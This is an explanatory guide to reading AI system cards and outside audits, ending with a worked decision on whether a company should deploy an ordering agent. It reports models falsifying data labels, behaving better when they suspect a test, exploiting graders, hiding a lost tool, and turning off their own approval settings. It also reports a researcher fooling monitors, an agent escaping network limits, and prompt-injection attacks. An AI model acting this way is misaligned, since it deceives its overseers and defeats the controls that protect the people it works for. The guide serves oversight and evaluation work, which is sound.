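UK AISI also tested whether Astra sabotages research on AI safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes the institute's methods, in which a model works as a coding assistant inside an AI laboratory. The study found no confirmed sabotage by the four models it tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with safety research. A researcher can see a refusal and turn to another tool, whereas sabotage does damage because it goes unnoticed.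 Astra sabotaged nothing and seldom refused. This result covers only the scenarios UK AISI tried, and the tests would not reveal a model that sabotages research only when it is sure nobody will find out.

### Apollo's false labels and evaluation awareness

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for strategic deception and sabotage, using six environments. In one, the model had to label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and Sol in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Sol's true rate probably lies between about 27% and 45%, but even the low end is more than 150 times Astra's measured rate.

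Astra falsified nothing in the 20,000 runs whose prompt explained the harm of inaccurate data. At the rate seen without that explanation, it would have falsified data about 34 times, so the explanation almost certainly made the difference. Astra may have responded to the harm, or the explanation may have made the task look more like a test. In runs where Astra did falsify data, it sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction when Apollo asked follow-up questions, according to OpenAI.

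Readers should take these figures from the card itself, because *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* gives Sol's rate as 0.36% instead of 36%, which makes Astra look only about twice as good as Sol on this test.

Apollo nevertheless said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or of misalignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often showed evaluation awareness, meaning signs that it suspected a test. At the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra expressed this suspicion in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for the comparison because Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning.

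A simple calculation shows how much depends on awareness that the model does not express. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r* when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, the measured rate is

(1 − *s*) × *r*

If *s* is 50.6%, the rate in situations the model believes are real is about twice the measured one. Astra's 0.17% would become 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's 36%, so voiced suspicion can't explain most of the difference between the models. But if Astra silently suspected a test in 99% of runs, its rate would be 100 times the measured one, or 17%. Nobody knows the true value of *s*, and it may be highest in the tasks that tempt the model most, since these tend to look the most artificial.

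Apollo's caution applies only to the low rate. The 17 runs with false labels still show that Astra will sometimes falsify data, so a laboratory that uses it for labelling has a reason to check samples by hand.

### How developers reply

One way developers address this problem is to build tests from real work. OpenAI did this in its simulation of past Codex tasks, where Astra voiced suspicion far less often than in Apollo's environments. Its rate of 9.6% was still well above the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models, so the simulation was not perfectly convincing either. OpenAI also looked for reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring, which it calls metagaming, and found almost the same rate in the simulation as in real use. It says this adds to its confidence in the method.

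*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to another of OpenAI's realism checks, in which Sol tried to tell real episodes from simulated ones. Sol found this difficult, but that doesn't show that Astra would. The critique suggests simulating Sol's past work and asking Astra to pick out the real episodes. That would be a fairer check, and a large customer could reasonably ask OpenAI for the result.

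Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, because even if a model suspects a test while handling a real order, what it does is its real conduct. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools internally and, with the exceptions described earlier, among customers. But monitoring can detect a problem only after it has begun, and developers report that their models' reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI says these safeguards cannot replace good alignment. A lead should ask how many alerts the monitor raised in a given period, how many were confirmed as misbehaviour by human reviewers, and how often the monitor missed misbehaviour that testers had planted.

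A developer can also limit the comparison to cases where the model seemed unaware that it was being tested. When OpenAI did this with the Codex simulation, Astra kept its lead over Sol in serious flags. However, the method misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

OpenAI also searches for what it calls oversight gaming, in which the model's reasoning about being watched appears to lead to its good behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports this in 3.4% of Astra's well-behaved runs on the planted-target test and treats it as a warning sign. The figure also means that about 97% of those runs contained no written sign that Astra held back because of the test. An AI monitor made these judgements by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI concedes that they don't establish cause. OpenAI adds that readers can treat tests with much metagaming like contaminated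 ones. By that standard, the planted-target test is one of the weaker tests in the card, though OpenAI features it near the top of the launch page.

### What "aligned" means in a system card

OpenAI has one result comparing models from different companies to support its claim that Astra is the world's most aligned model. On a set of computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused unintended harm in 2.4% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI used a generic harness to make the comparison fairer, but it chose the tasks itself, and the providers' safeguards still differed.

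The result supports a narrow claim about careful computer use. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* rates Fable 5.1 roughly ten times better than Astra at resisting prompt injection, so a buyer whose agent reads strangers' emails might rank the two models in the opposite order. The critique asks developers to say that a model did better on their tests when that is what they mean. It accepts that Astra is much better behaved than Sol in everyday use, but not that such tests show how a far more capable model would act when the stakes were high.

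This is a problem of construct validity, because "alignment" covers much more than any of these tests measures. The same problem arises in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low", although higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

The objection to that verdict is that Anthropic's evidence is too weak to support one as strong as "very low". Anthropic relied largely on how Opus 4.8 behaved in tests, and the model can often tell when it is being tested. Closely related Claude models did much of the grading, and they may share its blind spots. The objection is to Anthropic's level of confidence and doesn't imply that Opus 4.8 is dangerous.

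**Do the tests measure ordinary behaviour?** When UK AISI asked Opus 4.8 to tell test material from real use, it was right 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. This doesn't show that the model checks without being asked, or that it behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour by suppressing the model's internal signals of evaluation awareness. Cooperation with misuse, deception and important omissions all rose moderately, which supports the concern that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. However, when Anthropic suppressed meaningless signals as a check, one of them reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested about as much as the real ones did. The rise may therefore have come from disturbing the model in general.

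Anthropic's evidence from training supports the same conclusion, with similar doubts. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in unintended ways, while Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity suggested that it exploited a grader at a rate of about 0.5%. The higher figure includes some cases Anthropic considers harmless, and it averages over a period of training, so it isn't a rate for the finished model. Still, Anthropic agrees that reading the written reasoning may not be enough. The objection is correct that good behaviour in tests may not carry over fully to real use, but nobody has shown how large the difference is.

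**Are the judges too similar?** Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training records and scored how well the successor followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse also took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions, alongside Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's and found no large effect. That check can detect favouritism, but it would miss a bad action that both the judge and the successor consider acceptable, because the label would not change the judge's view.

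This part of the objection is sound but limited. A blind spot shared by judge and model would distort an estimate of overall risk more than a comparison between two Claude models, because the judge would overlook the same faults in both. Related judges can also be critical. When Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the card, it pointed out that no test looked for a model behaving well merely to influence its own training. UK AISI and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, provided some outside evidence, but UK AISI used fewer scenarios than Anthropic and some of the same auditing software. Grading by people or by another developer's model would be a better answer than the label check.

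**Does "very low" follow?** Anthropic's more specific statements are easier to defend. It reports no signs that the model pursues "coherent dangerous misaligned goals" across contexts, which describes what its search found. Another claim is close to what the test measured. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 failed to mention failures in 3.7% of its summaries of coding work, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.

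"Very low" is a judgement about risk, which depends not only on the model's conduct but also on what it can do, who can use it and what safeguards are in place. The judgement could therefore still be right even if the conduct tests are weak, but those tests can't distinguish a very low risk from a low one. The claim sheet should list "very low" as Anthropic's judgement and record the narrower findings separately, with the 79% and the identity of the graders beside them. A company whose staff confirm every payment can probably accept either level of risk. A ministry that plans to let Opus 4.8 act unsupervised on its internal systems needs evidence from its own trial before it treats the two levels as the same.

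## Judging who did the testing and on what terms

Anthropic did most of the testing of Opus 4.8 itself and used other Claude models to grade much of the work. A ministry that wants a second opinion can find one in most system cards, under a heading such as "external evaluations". But developers use "external" for several kinds of work, some of which add much more than others.

### Four kinds of outside work

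In the simplest kind of external testing, an outside organisation tests the model and the developer reports the result in its own document. The Astra card includes tests by five outside organisations. The testers may be entirely independent, but readers see their results in a document OpenAI published, alongside its own account of the model.

An evaluator can also publish its findings itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to the copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

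A third possibility is a review of the developer's argument. The reviewer reads the developer's safety case, often along with confidential material, and judges whether the conclusion follows. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. A reviewer can find a weak inference that more testing would not reveal, but usually depends on evidence the developer collected.

An audit checks whether the company does what it claims to do, which testing the model can't establish. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had left its biological weapons filters off for about 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months ending in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside tester could have attacked those filters for weeks, found them excellent, and never learned that some of the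 company's traffic bypassed them, while an auditor with access to the company's records might have noticed.

One METR project came close to an audit of a single safeguard. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes that with this access the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

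### Questions about the terms

The label matters less than the terms on which the outsiders worked. Six questions cover most of them:

- **Which version did they test, and with which safeguards?**
- **How long did they have?** Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one developer. The longest continuous access that any of them had before release was between two and three weeks.
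- **What could they see?** A tester who sees only the model's answers may miss misconduct that is plain in its reasoning.
- **Who chose the tests?** If the developer did, the outsider confirms a score but not that the developer asked the right question.
- **Who paid, and in what form?** METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR would lose something if a developer withdrew these, though much less than a firm that lives on testing fees.
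- **Who could edit, delay or block publication?** A right to remove trade secrets is common and reasonable. A right to change the conclusions would make the report the developer's own.

Removing secrets can still leave readers with little to check. METR's Frontier Risk Report stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not say this about its autumn study of the pace of research at Anthropic. According to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

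McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote in the statement ETV Bharat reproduced that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and both points can be true. A lead who trusts METR can use the finding, but should record it as METR's judgement, not as evidence examined by outsiders.

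*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish this kind of information with every result. An audit card has six headings: who the auditors are, what they set out to evaluate, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The paper found that most existing reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. Until evaluators adopt the format, a lead can fill in the six headings from the system card and ask the developer for whatever is missing.

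### The outside testers of Astra

The table applies these questions to the tests in the Astra card. "Not given" means OpenAI's account of the test leaves the point out.

| Tester | Subject | Version and access | Time | Origin of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version, with its reasoning visible for two days | Three days | Not given |
| UK AISI | Conduct, and how easily others can monitor the model | Version not given; saw the model's reasoning | "Limited", with no figure | Its own, at least for conduct |
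| SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release version, a version trained not to refuse, and two configurations with safeguards | Not given | At least partly its own |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Version not given; closed environments without public internet | Not given | At least partly its own |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | Version with safeguards on | Not given | Attacks from its own public competitions |

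For none of the five does OpenAI mention who paid or who approved the wording. These are the first blanks to ask about.

Apollo found low rates of misconduct, but the terms of its testing limit what those rates can prove. It had three days, which was enough to run tens of thousands of automated tests but left little time to read the results, notice something odd and build a new test around it. Apollo also couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so its work can't show whether Astra's better record comes with more suspicion of being tested.

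UK AISI had a different problem with access. It found that Astra can solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing out any reasoning, and can control what its written reasoning contains. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring. But the institute couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice. Customers normally see summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, and the institute reported that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. A company that plans to supervise an agent by reading the summaries should check that it receives them.

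SecureBio's work allows a rare check on one of OpenAI's results. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 virology questions that SecureBio had written. Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, which OpenAI does to estimate the most the model could know. SecureBio ran what appears to be the same test and reported 57.8%, but it left out refused questions. Leaving them out of OpenAI's result too gives about 60% (55.8 ÷ 92.7, since the model refused about 7.3% of the questions). The remaining gap of two points could easily be chance, given only some 300 questions, or a difference between versions. The two results therefore agree, which supports OpenAI's figure, although someone who compared 63.1% with 57.8% might have concluded that they disagree.

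The outside evidence on cyberattacks is weaker than OpenAI's own. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is the kind of target OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns. The most direct evidence for the Critical verdict comes from OpenAI's experts, who report that Astra broke into the official release of a widely used browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

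These findings don't conflict, because OpenAI let Astra work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents and Irregular may have allowed less. OpenAI withheld the names of the products to protect their users, so outsiders can't check its account. That is less worrying than usual here, because OpenAI gained little commercially by declaring its own model more dangerous than Irregular's results required. A lead would have good reason to distrust the verdict if a developer used unpublished internal tests to overrule an outsider's finding that its model was dangerous.

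### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its reviews, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk but criticised the arguments for them. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, read internal material and interviewed staff. Anthropic published the review alongside one by its own employees, and replied that it largely agreed with METR, though it did not endorse every concern.

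METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR considered some of the supporting claims weak but again agreed that the risk was very low.

METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic then planned changes to the text, and METR wrote a second version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for them. The second version has the same overall judgement, but METR recommends the original, which describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

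The August 2026 report followed the same pattern. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a heading by thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

A reviewer can reject the reasoning behind a conclusion and still accept the conclusion on other grounds. METR tests these models itself, and for the February review it also drew on confidential material, some of it from an earlier review.

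METR's criticism of Anthropic's method matters most for the next model. If METR is right that Opus 4.6 posed little risk, the flaws in Anthropic's argument do not harm customers of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic may apply the same method to a stronger model, where a weak argument could hide a real danger. The claim sheet should therefore record METR's view of the conclusion separately from its view of the argument. A ministry that relies on the August report should also ask Anthropic which of METR's criticisms it accepts and which methods it will change before its next report.

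### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The table sets out what each level would allow a reader to conclude.

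| Level | Status in January 2026 | Basis of the audit | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI | Largely information from the company, mainly about one system | The system had the stated properties when tested, if the company's information was correct |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | The claims hold up across more of the company's work, though a determined deception could succeed |
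| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Stronger confidence in the company as a whole, without excluding serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Enough verification to detect serious deception | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything important |

On this scale, the outside tests of Astra reach AAL-1 at best, since each covers some properties of one model. METR's autumn study of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including internal data and staff interviews, but it addressed only one question and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. No developer can currently offer an audit that would expose a well-organised deception, so a vendor that describes a model as "fully audited" is claiming too much.

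Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. The same rule is useful even with today's weaker reports. If an outsider tested an agent without internet access, the result should lapse once the customer connects the agent to the web. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments write audit requirements into procurement, with stricter requirements for areas such as health and defence. A ministry could do this in its next tender without waiting for a new law.

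Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if audits became routine. That is a reason to scrutinize the claim that audits are urgently needed, but hardly one to reject the scale. The paper warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and it proposes a body to oversee auditors, limits on moving between industry and audit jobs, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

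### Duties and pledges

Outside checking is still mostly voluntary. For example, a large developer can comply with California's SB 53 without using outside evaluators in its risk assessment, as long as it discloses that none took part. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks "sometimes lack" quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. It lists a commitment to third-party audits among Anthropic's strengths.

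Two state measures would go further, but neither helps with a purchase in 2026. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California has considered a registry of auditors. Before relying on either measure, a lead should check whether it is in force, which developers it covers, who qualifies as an auditor and how much of each audit will be public.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A customer can still use it by asking a signatory which auditor it has appointed and whether that auditor may publish.

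Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on 12 September 2026 in an essay calling for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. METR's study inside Anthropic began well before the pledge and is separate from it, according to McCandlish, quoted by Scripps News, so it doesn't show that the company has kept its promise. To judge the pledge, readers will need to know who selects the evaluators, whether they can see unreleased models, and whether they can report a problem without the company's permission.

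The power to request an outside review also does little if nobody uses it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested one for the August report but had not.

### Public trackers

Public trackers avoid some of these problems because one organisation runs the same tests on many models and publishes the results itself. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. The company writes the tests, runs them on new releases and promises to publish every result. It keeps the questions private so they don't end up in training data.

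In Gray Swan's test of safeguards meant to stop models from helping with chemical weapons, a single attack succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. System cards rarely compare models from different companies in this way. These rates are low partly because they count only one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would succeed at least once about 59% of the time against Neon and 19% against Astra. Gray Swan also covers some tests less fully than others, with results for 54 models on chemical weapons but only 20 on reward hacking, a test of how often an agent cheats at ordinary tasks.

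Gray Swan has a stake in the results because it makes tools for attacking AI systems and tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI. It has a reason not to offend the developers it works with, but also a reason to publish alarming results, which advertise the need for its services. Readers can't assume that these opposing interests cancel out.

Using identical tests for every model makes crude favouritism harder, but the questions are private, so outsiders can't check whether they are fair. The lead should ask Gray Swan which of the developers it rates are also its customers. The lead should also ask whether any of those developers has received attacks from the public competitions that supply the tracker, because a developer could have trained its models on them.

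Readers can compare several trackers to avoid depending on any one of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a ranking by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. The ranking estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Cost is easier to interpret than a success rate, because a ministry can compare it with what a criminal group could afford. However, FAR.AI has its own links to the industry and is one of the nine outside testers in the Future of Life Institute list.

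Concordia AI's platform covers 15 developers, including DeepSeek, so it is useful to buyers of Chinese models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which introduces the platform, argues that developers' self-assessments lack common standards and that one-off outside tests can't show change over time. A tracker can apply common standards and show change over time if its owner keeps the tests the same and continues to run them. The platform's first report covers the third quarter of 2025, so buyers need a later edition to choose among current models.

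These trackers can help the purchasing company choose between two models and notice when a new release does worse than the old one. None of them tests the company's own tool, which has the vendor's instructions and access to real payments.

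## From findings to an oversight decision

Trackers and system cards can help the purchasing company choose a model, but somebody still has to decide whether the tool may spend the company's money. Suppose the company has settled on a version that runs on GPT-6 Astra. The agent would read suppliers' emails, compare prices and place orders. The governance lead has a completed claim sheet and can turn it into a decision in five steps:

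1. State the use and its worst plausible harms.
2. Mark the claims that bear on those harms.
3. Rate each claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported.
4. Approve, approve with conditions, run a limited trial, or refuse.
5. Name the person who owns the residual risk.

Good documentation doesn't guarantee a good decision. Winecoff and Bogen's *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024) reviewed 21 empirical studies for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and found mixed evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI. The lead should therefore link every finding that matters to a control, a test or a refusal.

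### The use and its worst plausible harms

A statement of use should cover what the agent can read, what it can do and who can instruct it. The company might write, "The agent reads the office-supplies mailbox and approved price lists, and orders office supplies for six named buyers." Anything that sentence doesn't cover, such as staff records or building contracts, needs a separate decision.

The worst plausible harm is the most damaging result of one realistic failure, without assuming a string of unlikely ones. The agent might pay a fraudster who has emailed new bank details, or repeat an unwanted order until somebody notices. It might send one supplier's confidential prices to another, or accept contract terms by email. It might also say it has placed an order when it hasn't.

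Leaks need stricter prevention than bad orders, even if the two are equally likely. The company can cap its losses from bad orders and send some goods back, but it can't recall a price list once a competitor has read it.

Once the harms are written down, the lead can set aside most of the claim sheet. Astra's biology results aren't relevant to office supplies. Its Critical rating for cyber capability matters a little, because an agent with that capability could do more damage if it had wide access to the company's network. But the company should restrict that access whatever the rating.

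### What the workplace tests support

The most relevant evidence comes from OpenAI's simulated workplaces, which include email, messaging, browsing, project-management and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions on when to ask the user.

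| Unwanted outcome | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy | GPT-5.6 Terra, with policy | Control for the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 3.4% | 3.0% | 5.7% | – |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% | 4.6% | Spending limits and human approval |
| Data exfiltration | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% | Restricted data access |
| Unauthorised external communication | 1.7% | 1.4% | 6.6% | A list of permitted recipients |
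| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | No administrator rights |
| Security weakening | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | No administrator rights |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | No right to delete records |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | Limits that the agent cannot change |

The policy reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions by more than a third, so the vendor should include it. But even with OpenAI's instructions on when to ask, Astra still made such transactions in 4.3% of cases, so the company also needs a spending limit and an approval step in its payment system, where they work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

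OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks these rates are based on. By the method used earlier for Astra's and Sol's flags, it would take about 700 transaction tasks in each setting to show clearly that a fall from 6.8% to 4.3% wasn't luck. The policy probably does help in general, since it had a much larger effect on Sol.

Data exfiltration stayed about the same with the policy, so the company can't rely on instructions to prevent it. OpenAI doesn't explain this result. The model may detect that a purchase needs confirmation but not that a routine reply contains confidential information. Whatever the reason, the most dependable protection is to keep confidential material out of the agent's reach. For example, an agent that orders paper needs the supplier's current prices but not the records of last year's negotiations.

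The column for GPT-5.6 Terra, an older model, is useful if the vendor offers a choice of models. With the policy, Terra did almost as well as Astra on transactions and data exfiltration, the two outcomes that worry the company most. Astra's advantage is in external communication, where its rate was about a fifth of Terra's. A company that blocks messages to unknown recipients would gain less from paying for Astra.

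The scenarios were deliberately adversarial, so these rates can't be used to forecast losses. The real rate could be far lower for routine orders, or higher if the vendor leaves out the policy or gives the agent wider access than OpenAI did. The rates also don't reflect the cost of each incident, so a duplicate box of pens and a large fraudulent transfer would count equally. The results are still a reasonable guide to which failures the company should guard against first.

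Another of OpenAI's findings shows why the agent must not control its own limits. In the Codex simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code tests and merge finished work. Astra enabled every action available through its connections to other programs, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled the helper. An ordering agent that can edit its approval settings could likewise turn off approval for payments.

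Monitoring is a useful second line of defence, but it may be too slow for payments. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. A bank transfer might be impossible to recall after that long.

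### Rating the claims

The lead should phrase each claim as something the company needs to be true. A claim is supported if the tests resemble the use and their results agree. It is partly supported if the evidence comes from a different product or the results conflict. It is unsupported if nobody has published a relevant test, or if the results count against it.

Some of the best evidence relevant to the purchasing tool is in the Astra card's appendix on dots. Dots are always-on agents that read email and follow up on work by themselves, so they resemble the tool more than Codex does.

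| What the company needs | Evidence from OpenAI | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Astra oversteps less than Sol in office work | Lower or equal rates for every outcome in the workplace tests | Supported |
| A supplier's email can't redirect a payment | No successes from 16,600 attack emails sent to dots, but an 8.5% attack success rate in Gray Swan's test | Partly supported |
| The agent asks before it buys | Unauthorised transactions at 4.3%, in scenarios meant to provoke them | Partly supported |
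| The agent admits that it couldn't open a price list | Astra hid the loss of its search tool in 1.6% to 3.3% of runs, depending on the settings | Partly supported |
| The agent keeps one supplier's information from another | Data exfiltration at 4.5%, and more oversteps in long sessions | Unsupported |
| The agent orders the right item and quantity at the right price | No relevant test | Unsupported |

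The only fully supported claim compares two models, so it helps the company choose Astra over Sol but not decide whether to use an agent at all.

The email result is encouraging. OpenAI's automated attacker knew the confirmation policy and the agent's tools, and tried to make dots disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. It sent 166 attack emails to each of 100 simulated inboxes, mixed with 334 harmless ones. Emails in one inbox share a context, so the cautious way to apply the rule of three is to count inboxes rather than emails. On that basis, the result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 3% of such inboxes. The purchasing tool also differs from dots in its harness and instructions.

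The finding on long sessions is less reassuring. OpenAI gave dots an initial task, a series of related tasks and then a final one, and often changed the agent's permissions without announcing it. Dots exceeded their authority in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated these violations as moderate, with limited consequences, and saw no severe ones. But one of its examples of a moderate violation is carrying information between unrelated tasks, which for the purchasing company could mean quoting one supplier's price to another. The company should ask the vendor to start a new session for every order.

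### What the company has to test itself

The vendor's tool has its own instructions, connections and limits, and OpenAI tested none of them. The company should test how often the agent tries to do something wrong and, separately, whether its controls stop a bad order.

A person can test the controls without AI by logging in with the agent's account and trying to order above the limit, send money to a new bank account, open a restricted folder and turn off the approval step. All four attempts should fail every time. If one succeeds, the company should fix the control before it tests the agent.

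To test the agent, the company can replay past orders in a copy of the purchasing system that can't send real payments. A buyer compares each draft with the order a person placed at the time. The company then adds difficult cases based on the harms it has listed:

- An email from a known supplier's address gives new bank details.
- A supplier asks what a competitor charges.
- A request says "the usual amount" when the last three orders differed.
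- The price list is unavailable.
- A buyer withdraws permission halfway through an order.
- The only reply to a request for approval is an out-of-office message.

OpenAI's results suggest that the test of a withdrawn permission is worth repeating many times. Dots handled all 17 cases in which OpenAI explicitly changed a permission during a task, but that many successes can't rule out a failure rate of about 16%.

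The company should run each difficult case in several versions, with the model and reasoning setting it will use. It should also write down in advance which results would end the project, because after months of preparation a team will be tempted to explain away a failure.

### Choosing among the four decisions

Outright approval makes sense when the important claims are supported, or when the company could easily absorb the worst harm. Letting the tool summarise public catalogues would probably qualify.

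Approval with conditions is appropriate when the company has controls that work even if the model misbehaves. For example, if the payment provider rejects any order above $500 and any spending beyond $5,000 a day, the agent can't spend more than $25,000 in a five-day week, and the company can calculate that maximum without knowing how often the agent errs.

A limited trial is better when the company can easily find out the missing facts and keep any harm small in the meantime. Refusal is right when a single failure would be intolerable and no control can prevent it, or when the vendor won't identify the model.

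The ordering agent should get a limited trial because two claims it depends on are unsupported and the company can test both. Refusing now would be defensible, but the company would learn nothing more about a tool whose risks it can limit. The case for approving the tool immediately, with a person confirming each order, is weaker than it looks because, at 40,000 orders a year, buyers would have to check about 160 per working day. At a minute each, that takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, and people who see long runs of correct orders tend to stop looking carefully. A trial with 50 orders a day is easier to check properly.

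The owner of the residual risk should have the authority to stop the tool and the budget to cover its mistakes. In this company, that is the finance director. The vendor can accept some liability by contract, but it can't decide how much loss or disruption the company should tolerate. The governance lead shouldn't own the risk either, because the lead's job includes telling the owner when the risk has grown too large.

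### The decision memo

The finance director needs one page, with the claim sheet attached.

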